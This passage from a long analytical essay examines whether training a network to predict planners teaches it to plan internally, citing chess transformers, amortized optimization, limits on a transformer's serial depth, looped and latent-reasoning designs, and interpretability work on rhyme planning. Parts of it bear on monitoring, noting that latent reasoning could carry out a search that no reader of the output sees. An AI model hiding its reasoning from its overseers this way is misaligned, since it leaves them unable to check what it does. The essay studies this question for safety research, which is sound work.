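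The encrypted game shows a weakness in the other defence, that the post is only about what training rewards. Training can reward a skill without guiding a learner towards it. A player who has got halfway to breaking RSA still wins a third of the time. A network predicting the opponent's move would have a loss of 1.58 bits if it gave each option a probability of one third, and its loss would stay there until it could extract some information from the encrypted message.

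Premise 1 still holds in this case, since better predictions would lower the loss, but training does nothing to develop the ability the network would need to make them. Most human writing is easier to learn to predict, because a slightly better understanding of the subject usually leads to slightly better predictions. The same is probably true of planning. A network that compares routes for the next few streets should predict some of the route-finder's turns better than one that always predicts a turn towards the destination.

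### Predicting a planner

Many planners always give the same output for the same input. Anyone with the planner's program, its input and enough time can predict the output perfectly by running the program and putting all their probability on the result. For a route-finder with a fixed map, this brings the loss to zero, so greater skill can't lower it further. A predictor can lower its loss by getting as good as the planner, but it never has to solve a harder problem than the planner did.

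A predictor without enough time to run the planner might need more information than the planner contains. Finzi and colleagues found a similar effect with rule 54, which produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. A network that predicted the final row directly had to learn many of these patterns and what happens when they meet. A network that worked through the intermediate rows did worse at first, but with enough computation it suddenly became the better choice, and the estimated length of the best program fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think this network had probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly.

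Prediction also gets harder when the planner's goal is missing from the data. Suppose a driver is going to one of four equally likely addresses. The shortest routes to two of them start north, one starts east and one starts west. The planner knows the address and computes one route. Without the address, the predictor's best forecast for the first turn is 0.5 for north and 0.25 each for east and west, which has an average loss of 1.5 bits. To make this forecast, it needs to know how all four routes begin. If the driver goes north, it then needs to know where the two remaining routes separate. Its average loss over the whole trip is 2 bits, the entropy of the address, and a predictor that can't work out the routes has a higher loss.

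With a thousand possible addresses, the predictor might have to consider a thousand routes. A single search outwards from the start can find the shortest routes to every address at once, so the extra work need not be a thousand times as much. There is no equally convenient way to work out what a chess player would do under each of a thousand plans.

Finzi and colleagues quote an example of a hidden plan from Ilya Sutskever. To predict the murderer's name just before a detective novel reveals it, a network has to infer who did it from the clues. The author may have picked the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards, without ever having to solve the case. Hidden information has a similar effect. A network trained on records of poker games that include the bets but not the cards has to account for the hands each player might hold and how they would bet with each one.

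Randomness can also make an optimizer's output harder to predict than to produce. Suppose a planner searches partly at random and chooses route A 70% of the time and route B 30% of the time. Someone who runs it once and puts all their probability on the result will often be wrong, with an infinite loss each time. They need the probabilities, and estimating these by brute force takes many runs. Even a hundred runs would typically leave an error of about 5 percentage points. A predictor might find the probabilities with less computation by some other method.

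In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, titotal argued that prediction is a poor way to learn strong chess. A network trained only on human games would get better by modelling how someone like Magnus Carlsen plays, and it would still lose to Stockfish, an engine built to win. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If each game record begins by naming the winner, a good enough network could play at a superhuman level when told that its side wins.

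That seems too optimistic. Suppose that in some position people find a strong move 10% of the time and win 70% of those games, and play an ordinary move 90% of the time and win 50% of those. The strong move then appears in 0.07/(0.07 + 0.45), or about 13%, of the games they won. A perfect predictor that is given the result would still assign the ordinary move a higher probability. But raising the strong move's probability from 10% to 13% requires information about how much that move improves the chances of winning, which the players may not have had.

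Finzi and colleagues tried a similar reordering on chess games from Lichess, putting the final board position either before or after the moves. The games were harder to predict with the position first, and networks trained in that order extracted more structure by the researchers' measure. After further training, these networks were clearly better than the others at judging which side was ahead and by how much, but only about as good at finding the best move in puzzles. They seem to have learned more about chess positions from the harder prediction task without getting better at choosing moves.

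## Shortcuts: learning a planner's results without its search

Premise 2 is that no method using less computation than planning can get the loss below some level. For any particular planner, a single shortcut that is accurate enough and uses less computation would refute the premise, since the loss doesn't depend on how a network arrives at its predictions. The premise may therefore hold for some problems and fail for others.

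### Solving each problem, or learning from solved ones

The route-finder solves a new optimization problem for every trip. In the notation of Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, it computes

y*(x) = argmin over y of f(y; x)

where x is the problem (a start and a destination), y ranges over the possible answers, and f is the cost of an answer, here the length of the route. This is direct optimization.

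Amortized optimization does most of the work in advance. Someone collects many problems with their solutions and picks a function ŷ with adjustable parameters θ, such as a neural network. Training then looks for

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ loss(ŷ(x; θ), y*(x)) ]

where E is the average over the problems. After that, a new problem takes only one evaluation of the function. To amortize a cost is to spread it out, and here the cost of training is spread over all later uses. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network answered a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while an optimizer that started from scratch took 8 seconds to find answers of the same quality.

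If the loss is cross-entropy, the second formula describes a network learning to predict a planner's outputs. The network is given only the printed routes, not f.

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, Beren Millidge applied the distinction to AI safety. He points out that a direct optimizer with unlimited computing power finds the best answer, while more computing power brings an amortized optimizer closer to the distribution of answers in its training data, including any mistakes. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough time, whereas an amortized player has to see millions of games, and its play in unfamiliar positions depends on how well the function it learned generalizes.

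The amortization gap measures how much worse the learned function's answers are than the best ones:

gap = E[ f(ŷ(x; θ); x) − f(y*(x); x) ]

The term comes from variational inference, a method that fits a simple probability distribution to each data point. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) measures the amortization gap by comparing the distributions a network proposes with the best available for each data point. On three image datasets, the gap made up more of the total error when the images were harder to model, and a larger network reduced the gap.

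The amortization gap is different from the shortfall D in premise 2, which measures how badly the network predicts the planner. Suppose two routes are equally short, and the route-finder always prints the one that starts north. A network that always chooses the other route has an amortization gap of zero but a very high loss. A network can also have a low loss but a large amortization gap, if it predicts nearly every turn correctly but sends one trip in a hundred across a bridge that doesn't exist.

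### Problems small enough for a table

Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 positions that can arise in play, including the empty board and finished games. The game is over in 958 of them, so a table with 4,520 entries can give a move for every other position. A simple program that follows every line of play from the empty board visits 549,946 positions, counting repeats. Once the program has done this and filled in the table, a player can look up each move without searching.

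A few rules also produce perfect play. The player completes a line if possible, and otherwise blocks the opponent's line. If neither applies, the player creates two threats at once or stops the opponent from doing so. Failing that, the player prefers the centre, then a corner, then a side. The first rule could be described as a search one move deep, and in that sense even these rules involve a little planning, while the table doesn't compare options at all.

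The table also predicts the planner better than the rules do. Every opening move leads to a draw under perfect play, so a planner might always open in the top left corner because its program lists that square first. Rules that open in the centre would play just as well but predict this planner badly, whereas the table can record its actual choice. If the planner picks at random among equally good moves, the table can store the probability of each. In both cases D is zero, so premise 2 is false for tic-tac-toe at every level of loss.

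The same is true of a much larger problem. On a fixed street map, the best next turn depends only on where the taxi is and where it is going. The 4,580 intersections on Vafa and colleagues' map of Manhattan make about 21 million pairs of position and destination. At three bits per turn, a table of the best turn for every pair would take up about 8 megabytes. This table would pass the detour test that their network failed, because after each forced turn it would still give the best next turn from the new intersection. Passing the test therefore wouldn't show that a network plans, although failing it is good evidence that the network doesn't.

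Tables soon become impractical, though. A map with 10 million intersections would need a table of nearly 40 terabytes, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of intersections. The map itself, which is all a route-finder needs to store, grows roughly in proportion to the number of intersections. Chess has something like 10^44 legal positions, too many for a complete table, so a shortcut for chess has to be a set of patterns that covers positions nobody has recorded.

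### Where planning becomes cheaper

In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, LessWrong users habryka and dxu discuss when such patterns stop being enough. dxu compares specifying good behaviour by its outcome, such as checkmate, with specifying it by a list of constraints on the steps that lead there. In tic-tac-toe the list is short. As problems get longer, the possible sequences of steps multiply and a useful list of constraints grows with them, while the description of the outcome can stay the same length. dxu concludes that reasoning from outcomes will generally beat rules about steps in complex environments, unless the search takes too much computation to run.

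That exception matters a lot for a network with a fixed number of layers. dxu expects the best method under limited computation to combine rules of thumb for evaluating intermediate positions with a search that connects them. Most strong game programs work this way. Millidge notes that AlphaGo uses a learned function to suggest promising moves and evaluate positions, so it needs much less search.

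dxu leaves open where the crossover lies. habryka replied that five years earlier he would have put it "very long before" the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that learning about individual steps had taken language models surprisingly far. Models have since reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad, but they did so by writing long chains of reasoning and had been through reinforcement learning. Their success doesn't tell us what prediction alone can put into a single pass.

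There is some evidence for a crossover outside language models. Amos reports that amortized methods typically can't match the accuracy of standard algorithms. Amortized methods work best on a narrow range of problems whose solutions change smoothly from one problem to the next. Chess solutions don't change smoothly, since moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning sacrifice into a blunder. Finzi and colleagues' experiment with rule 54 also had a crossover, but between shortcuts and simulation, and simulation doesn't involve choosing between options.

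Recognizing a pattern can also work better than search on very long problems, if the pattern makes the intermediate moves irrelevant. In chess, a fortress is a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. A search of limited depth may never reach the point where this becomes clear, but a player who knows the pattern can recognize it at once. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the team behind the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, gives an example in which a network with 240 million parameters finds the only drawing move and judges the position to be a draw.

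### A chess network trained on Stockfish

The chess engine Stockfish combines a search over future moves with a small neural network that evaluates positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how much of Stockfish's ability a larger network could learn without the search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a move, and would have taken more than 24 years on a single processor.

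They then trained transformers to predict these estimates, sorted into 128 bands. The largest had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. To play, a program ran the network on every legal move and chose the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. Only 1.33% of the test puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so the network couldn't have solved most of the puzzles from memory.

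Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament among their networks, Stockfish, and two engines that had learned by playing against themselves (AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero). The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available game points.

| Player | Search during play | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | no | 2025 | 88.9% |
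| Transformer, 136 million | no | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, as used for training | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, move predictions only | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero with search | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move predictions only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with search | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The largest transformer also reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs there. In the tournament it was rated 412 points below its teacher, Stockfish, so it would score about 9% against it. It also failed 23 times as many puzzles as Stockfish. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but doubling the size from there added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger networks would close the gap.

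The results for AlphaZero and Leela also bear on premise 2. dxu points out that AlphaZero's network learns to imitate the move probabilities that its search produces, and expects such a network to compute more than one move ahead internally. But the network's predictions eventually stop improving with training, while running a search still helps. In the tournament, search added 693 points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela, so both networks played much worse without search even though they had been trained to predict its results.

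The largest transformer's errors support the same conclusion. Strong chess players who reviewed its games thought most of its losses to other programs each came from a single tactical blunder. In one game, it strongly favoured a rook capture that Stockfish rated a mistake. On its next move, its evaluation matched Stockfish's. A search that applied the network's own evaluation one turn ahead would probably have caught the error.

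The network also sometimes switched between plans in winning positions without finishing the game. This weakness came from its training data, though it is easy to mistake for a lack of planning. The data gave every forced checkmate the same score of 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so training did not favor the quicker one. In games on Lichess, when the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%, the researchers let Stockfish choose among them, which is a small exception to the claim that the network played without search.

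The playing program also compares the expected results of about 30 legal moves, so by the definition used here it is already a planner, though it looks only one move ahead. A network that predicts Stockfish's chosen move directly is a better test of premise 2. Ruoss and colleagues trained one with 9 million parameters. It matched Stockfish's choice in 56.7% of positions and solved 65.7% of the puzzles. A network of the same size that evaluated each move reached 63.0% and 83.3%, but it had about 30 times as many training examples. Even with equal numbers of examples, the move-predicting network was still about 250 Elo points weaker. The researchers suspect this is mainly because the best move alone carries less information than scores or a full set of move probabilities.

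They also reported that their smallest network's rating against bots fell from 2054 to 1539 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. One might expect such a drop from a network trained on ordinary games. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tests a similar network, trained on Stockfish 17, on unfamiliar positions. It reports compositionality, the ability to combine familiar elements in new arrangements. This takes more than matching whole positions to remembered ones, but a network could do it without comparing lines of play.

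For premise 2, these studies show that a network can perform well without a search program around it, but not that the network itself does no search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* cites work on look-ahead inside an older Leela network, so "searchless" safely describes only the program that runs the network. The remaining gap to Stockfish fits premise 2, since a network without enough planning would get stuck above the threshold. It also fits the simpler explanation that the network was too small or had too little data to learn a better shortcut.

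### Adding search to a network that predicts people

If very accurate prediction requires planning, extra planning should make a predictor more accurate. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* using Maia, a family of networks that predict the moves of human chess players of a given strength. Each network learned from about 10 million Lichess games by players within a 100-point rating band.

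The researchers ran a search of 50 rounds on top of each network. Every round follows one line of play from the current position. At each step, the search picks the move with the highest score, which is the move's average result in earlier rounds plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves that the network rates as likely and that the search has rarely tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win, and this estimate updates the averages along the line. After 50 rounds, the search predicts that the player will make the move that the search tried most often.

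A setting controls the size of the bonus. A large bonus keeps the search close to the network's original prediction, and a small one lets it favor the moves it rates highest. The table shows how often each version's top prediction was correct.

| Players' rating | Network alone | With search, best setting | With search, smallest bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100–1199 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| 1500–1599 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
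| 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

Search helped most with the strongest players, perhaps because they plan further ahead, as Jacob and colleagues suggest. Giving the search too much freedom made the predictions worse, because people don't always find the best move. In Go, search raised the accuracy of a network trained on professional games from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some extra processing of the search's output, the cross-entropy loss also improved in both games, so the benefit wasn't limited to the top prediction.

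This is good evidence that planning can help a network predict a planner. The search supplied something that the Maia network for the strongest players hadn't learned. That network also played hundreds of Elo points below the people it imitated. With search, some versions beat the original network in more than 90% of games and predicted people's moves better than it did.

But accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points. The network had already captured most of what this method could predict, apparently without that much search. Part of the gain may have come from using the network's estimates of who would win, which its original move predictions didn't use directly. However, 50 rounds is a short search and a crude model of how people plan, so a better model might have helped more.

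The experiment doesn't establish that planning was necessary. A larger network trained on more data might have reached the same accuracy by learning better patterns. To support premise 2, an experiment would have to show that no shortcut of practical size could match that accuracy, and testing a few networks probably can't show that.

### A shortcut can be exact

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that shortcuts can be exact for a large class of step-by-step computations, so even a loss of zero would not rule out a shortcut there. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed number of possible states. It reads symbols one at a time, and its next state depends on its present state and the symbol it reads. The obvious way to find its state after T symbols is to make T updates in sequence.

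Suppose a taxi drives along a street with three stops, numbered 1 to 3. A command to go right moves it one stop to the right, unless it is already at stop 3. We can write that command as a table: 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3, and 3 stays at 3. We can also combine two commands into one table without knowing where the taxi starts. The table for going right twice sends every stop to stop 3.

We can group the commands however we like, as long as we keep them in order. So we can combine the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. Each later round combines the previous round's results in pairs. A sequence of 1,024 commands takes 10 rounds instead of 1,024 updates, and the answer is exact wherever the taxi starts.

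Some automata allow even shorter computations. To check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, an automaton can switch between two states each time it reads a 1. A network can instead add up all the digits at once and check whether the total is odd. It doesn't need more layers for longer strings, though it has to represent larger totals precisely.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* shows that transformers can represent shortcuts like these with far fewer layers than the automaton takes steps, and uses algebra to describe which automata need only a fixed number of layers. In its experiments, ordinary gradient-based training also found such shortcuts. Such a network could have a shortfall of zero without going through the generator's steps, so perfect prediction can't show that a network copies the generator's procedure.

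This result is weaker evidence against premise 2 than it first appears. An automaton follows its rules without choosing between options, so it isn't a planner. It also has a fixed number of states, whereas a planner may have to track more possibilities as a problem grows. Theorems about circuit depth suggest that some computations can't be compressed into a few layers. And a parallel search that compared the same options in fewer rounds would still be a search. So the result makes premise 3 easier to believe, because a network might fit planning into fewer layers than the planner takes steps.

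### A learned function can contain a search

Several commenters on Millidge's post objected that calling a network an amortized optimizer only describes how it learned. They argued that the best way to map problems to solutions might be to solve them, in which case training could produce a function that performs direct optimization each time it runs. One commenter added that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that the many functions an ordinary network can represent could well include one.

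Amos describes functions of this kind, called semi-amortized models, which include the steps of an optimizer. Such a function might make a first guess and then improve it several times by checking the objective f. Training adjusts the whole procedure to solve a family of problems, but the procedure still runs an optimization for each one.

Training may also produce such a procedure without anyone designing it. In one type of experiment, a network reads several pairs of numbers generated by a hidden linear rule and must predict the missing half of a new pair. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that, under certain assumptions, networks trained on such tasks learn to behave like gradient descent. The network would improve an internal estimate of the rule in steps while its parameters stayed fixed. The paper adds that it is unclear how far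 these findings extend beyond the set-ups studied. Fitting a straight line is also much easier than planning, because each step leads smoothly towards a single best answer and there is no tree of alternatives to explore.

This objection makes it harder to use amortized training to refute premise 2, but it doesn't make the premise true. The commenter who considered the architecture question open also argued that language models probably do something close to search within a forward pass, since they imitate goal-seeking people quite well. The reply was that training on a huge amount of data might produce rules of thumb that add up to the same behaviour. Both explanations fit the models' outputs, as they do for the chess networks.

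If planning means comparing options by their expected results, premise 2 is false for small problems and plausible for large ones without patterns that allow shortcuts. For chess, nobody has shown how low the loss would have to be for the premise to hold. We could instead count any computation that reproduces a planner's choices as planning, which would make the premise true by definition. But then a lookup table for tic-tac-toe would be a planner, and we couldn't use the premise to infer anything about what happens inside a network.

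Millidge accepts that a learned function could contain a direct optimizer. He thinks the main obstacle is the architecture, since a single forward pass leaves little room for the repeated steps and branches of a search. He therefore considers powerful optimizers within a single pass unlikely, but says he is fairly uncertain.

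## How much planning fits inside the network

Millidge doubts premise 3, that some setting of the network's parameters can implement the planner's computation. Networks can store a great deal and do billions of calculations for each token, but they are more tightly limited in how many steps they can take one after another.

### The longest chain of steps

Suppose a planner takes 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a network has 100 layers. If each layer can carry out one step, a single forward pass completes only the first 100. Wider layers could work on many plans at once, but none would get past step 100. The network needs at least ten passes to finish, and each pass before the last has to output enough information for the next to continue.

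Information inside a transformer only moves upwards through the layers. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed for all the earlier tokens, but a result that first appears in the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a written token. The network therefore can't avoid writing just by rereading its own earlier work. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits. Naming two intersections on Vafa and colleagues' map of Manhattan takes about 25 bits, and a search may have to keep track of hundreds of intersections, so writing out a search usually takes far more than ten tokens.

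Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this limit by splitting a network's calculation into simple operations on one or two numbers, then finding the longest chain in which each operation depends on the one before. They calculated that this chain is at most 11,662 operations long for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. The network does roughly 50 billion operations per token, so nearly all of them run in parallel.

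A network that can store far more than another may still have a lower limit on sequential steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analysed a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. Using the same automatic method for both, they calculated a limit of 4,096 sequential operations for this 91-billion-parameter design and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

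Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for the chain in a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, S is the number of tokens it reads, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 100 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072, the depth is 8,600. Doubling d raises it only to 9,000, while doubling L raises it to 17,200. Most of the 86 operations in each layer add up long sums, so a layer can carry out far fewer than 86 steps of a plan.

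A large enough network could escape the limit by storing a table of every answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an exponentially large shallow circuit can compute any function this way. Such a table would predict the planner's outputs without planning, like the one for tic-tac-toe. But Sheffield and colleagues report that complexity theorists doubt there is any good general way to substitute width for depth in networks of practical size.

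### When a plan needs fewer steps than the planner takes

The example of 1,000 steps assumes that no method reaches the answer by a shorter chain, but a much shorter one exists for finding routes on a fixed map. The method starts with a table of the distances between neighbouring intersections. In each round, it tries every possible midpoint for every pair of intersections and keeps the shortest combination. The first round gives the best routes of up to two streets, the second up to four, and the third up to eight. After 13 rounds the table covers routes of up to 8,192 streets, more than any shortest route on a map of 4,580 intersections can need.

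A* might take thousands of sequential steps to find one of these routes. The table method takes 13 rounds, but each round compares about 96 billion combinations, which is more than the number of arithmetic operations Gemma 3 27B does for a token. The table method does compare routes, so a network that used it would be planning, though not in the way A* does.

Planning under uncertainty probably can't be shortened like this. In a Markov decision process, each action can have several outcomes with known probabilities, and the planner looks for the actions with the highest expected total reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result that, under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of practical size and low depth can solve this problem in general, although an ordinary computer can in a reasonable time. They infer that it would be hard for a network of limited depth to do much planning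 in one pass.

### What the theorems cover

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the best-known limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. If the number of layers is fixed and the precision of the network's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers of gates, where the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length and a gate can take a majority vote among any number of inputs. TC0 includes multiplication and sorting.

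Concluding that a transformer can't do a task in one pass also requires showing that the task lies outside TC0. For most tasks of interest, this depends on unproven conjectures. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives two examples of tasks that fixed-depth transformers can't do if the standard conjectures are true. One is recognizing regular languages, which amounts to tracking the state of a finite automaton. The other is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether any path connects two nodes.

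Both become possible if the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. This growth is slow, since each doubling of the input adds only a fixed number of layers, and an input a thousand times longer is about ten doublings longer. *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* compares layers to rounds of messages between many computers, and shows that transformers of logarithmic depth can solve several graph problems. It also shows that much shallower transformers can't solve them, assuming a conjecture about what such groups of computers can do.

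The theorems describe what happens when a network's depth stays fixed and its inputs grow without limit, so they don't show that a particular network can't plan a particular route. If each round of the table method took two layers, 13 rounds would take 26, well within a 100-layer network's depth. But the network would still have to fit each round's 96 billion comparisons into those two layers.

Other theorems describe what a transformer gains by writing out intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal found that it gains little if the number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. If the number of steps is proportional to the length itself, the transformer can recognize every regular language. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, a slightly modified transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial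 time, including planning in Markov decision processes.

Guhao Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations by writing out the steps. If a standard conjecture about TC0 is true, a transformer of fixed depth that gives the answer directly would have to grow faster than any power of the problem's length. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes about T steps can compute anything a circuit of T gates can.

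The proofs that written steps help don't rely on unproved conjectures, unlike the claims about what a single pass can't do. But these proofs show only that suitable parameters exist, and training might never find them.

### Answering without writing anything down

In December 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated models' time horizons for solving mathematics problems without a chain of thought. A model's horizon is the time a person would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. According to Subramani, models had horizons of 2 to 3 minutes, doubling roughly once a year, until September 2026, when early estimates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggested about 30 minutes.

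The figure for Astra is very rough because Astra gets almost everything right on many of the existing tests, and few of them are long enough to challenge it. A horizon in minutes is also a poor measure of the number of sequential steps. A person might spend half an hour trying approaches that fail, while the model recognizes the type of problem at once.

Subramani first suspected that Astra had seen the test problems in training, so he wrote 24 prompts of his own, most of them questions in which each fact leads to the next. He ran each one at least 20 times on Astra and on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. He told the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported that neither used any reasoning tokens.

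One question starts from Belgrade, whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to take three steps: recall the inventor, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Subramani made the question harder by describing Belgrade only as the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube, then the Danube only as the longest river through Ulm, and finally Ulm only as Einstein's birthplace.

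| Question starts from | Steps | GPT-6 Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani concludes that Astra can take roughly four or five such steps when at least one of the facts is fairly rare, and Sol two or three. This was an informal test of two models, and a model might sometimes get the right answer without taking every step. The questions also don't involve planning, since each has only one path to follow. But a planner that looks several moves ahead has to follow chains like these for more than one option, so it's hard to see how a model that fails after five steps could do a deep search in a single pass.

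That argument is weaker for skills a model has been trained on more. Recalling an unusual fact about an airport may take many layers, while a chess network might handle a move in one or two. The number of steps per pass probably varies a lot between subjects, and nobody has measured it for planning in general.

### Running the same layers twice

Astra's results are surprising because its depth may not have increased much. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

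Press reports suggested that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once before producing a token, though OpenAI hasn't published the architecture. Sebastian Raschka explains that looping adds hidden computation in the same way as ordinary extra layers. A block of 60 layers that runs twice has about the depth of 120 different layers.

Subramani suspects that looping helps a network chain facts together more than the extra depth alone would suggest. Suppose a network stores its knowledge of rivers in layer 30 but identifies the Danube as the subject of the question only at layer 60. An ordinary network can't return to layer 30 without writing something down, while a looped one can return on its next round. That would explain the results, but so would better training, because earlier models may have been using much less than their full depth.

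*From Growing to Looping* (2026) gives the idea some support. It reports on networks that had gained layers during training. Repeating a middle block when running them improved performance on some basic reasoning tasks by up to a factor of two, though the networks had never trained with repeated layers. The repetition also made the networks deeper, so the result doesn't separate Subramani's explanation from the simpler one.

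A more radical design, latent reasoning, would remove the ceiling. The network feeds its internal state back into its first layer instead of converting it to a token, so the hidden chain grows with each round. A 100-layer network could take 1,000 steps in ten rounds. Among open-weight models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none whose depth exceeds 17,000 operations, but even fairly small latent-reasoning models could go far beyond that. Premise 3 would be much easier to accept for such a network, and a reader of its output would see none of the search.

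### Choosing a rhyme in advance

These tests measure how long a chain a network can follow, but not whether it plans. Rhyming, as in Yudkowsky's rap battle, is a better test of planning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before it writes the line.

They approximated parts of the network with "features", units that tend to respond to a recognizable concept, and traced how these influenced one another. They then tested their explanations by changing the features in the original network. In one example, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and the model wrote the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

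Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token between the two lines, before the model wrote any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped the model choose "like" in the middle of that line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.

Lindsey and colleagues then activated the features for either "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 randomly sampled poems. In 70% of cases the model ended its line with the word they had chosen, usually by building a sentence that led up to it. In the couplet about the carrot, this kind of change affected the last word only when made at the newline.

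This is good evidence that the model picks an ending and writes towards it. It considers more than one ending, and its choice affects the words before the ending. But Lindsey and colleagues don't show that it compares the lines each ending would lead to, as a full planner would. The hidden chain of steps also seems short, going from a sound to some candidate words to a phrase that could precede one of them.

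The researchers report finding features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed the features. Their tracing gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present the successes. They also studied the finished Claude 3.5 Haiku model, so their results don't show that predicting text taught it to choose rhymes in advance.

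Researchers have since looked for the same behaviour in open models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that all the models it tested could be steered towards a different rhyme by changing their internal state at the last word of the first line. Making the change at the newline worked in only some of them. The paper also tested answers that needed different articles, such as "an" before "eye". In all 23 models, steering the model towards a noun also affected the article it produced before the noun. This only requires anticipating a word or so ahead, which is much easier than planning a line.

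*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found a more limited ability in the Qwen-3 family. The researchers weakened the features for a couplet's original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, then tended to switch to the new rhyme. To test whether the models had also chosen the words before the rhyme to suit it, the researchers kept those words but stopped altering the features. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. It should have fitted badly if the earlier words had been written for the new rhyme, so the researchers conclude that these models plan forward, by choosing a rhyme in advance, but not backward, by choosing earlier words to fit it. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do both.

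Reading the future rhyme from a network's activity doesn't show that the network uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) sets a stricter test, which replaces the internal state at one point with the state from a couplet that has a different rhyme and checks whether the model's ending changes to match. The steering experiments are closer to this test than to reading, so they are much better evidence of planning than the readouts of the taxi's position in the Manhattan networks.

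### Thinking within one token or across many

The rhyming results also bear on an argument between habryka and dxu about what next-token training teaches. habryka accepts that a model could do a long search by writing out the steps. But he thinks training teaches a model to be a "1-token reasoner", which uses all its computation to predict the next token and doesn't learn to choose tokens that will help it later.

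His example is a long mathematics problem whose statement might drop out of the model's context window. Restating the problem every so often would be a good strategy, but if the people who wrote the training text didn't do that, the model learns that restating is unlikely. During training, the model predicts each token from the real text so far, then continues from the real token, whatever it predicted. So it never learns that restating the problem would have improved its later predictions.

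Habryka describes a "2-token reasoner", whose training would consider pairs of tokens the model might produce and adjust the first according to how it affected the second. Extending this to thousands of tokens would reward the model for planning its own text. He expects that to produce quite different thinking, and regards reinforcement learning as one way to train a model like this.

A commenter replied that a model which samples from its predicted probabilities isn't greedy in this sense. By the chain rule of probability,

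log P(whole text) = Σ log P(each token, given the tokens before it)

so predicting every token well is the same as predicting the whole text well. This is right, but it doesn't answer habryka's objection. The sum covers text that someone else wrote, and a perfect predictor would restate the problem only as often as the writers did. The formula does show that next-token training can reward a model for learning long-range structure, as long as that structure is in the data.

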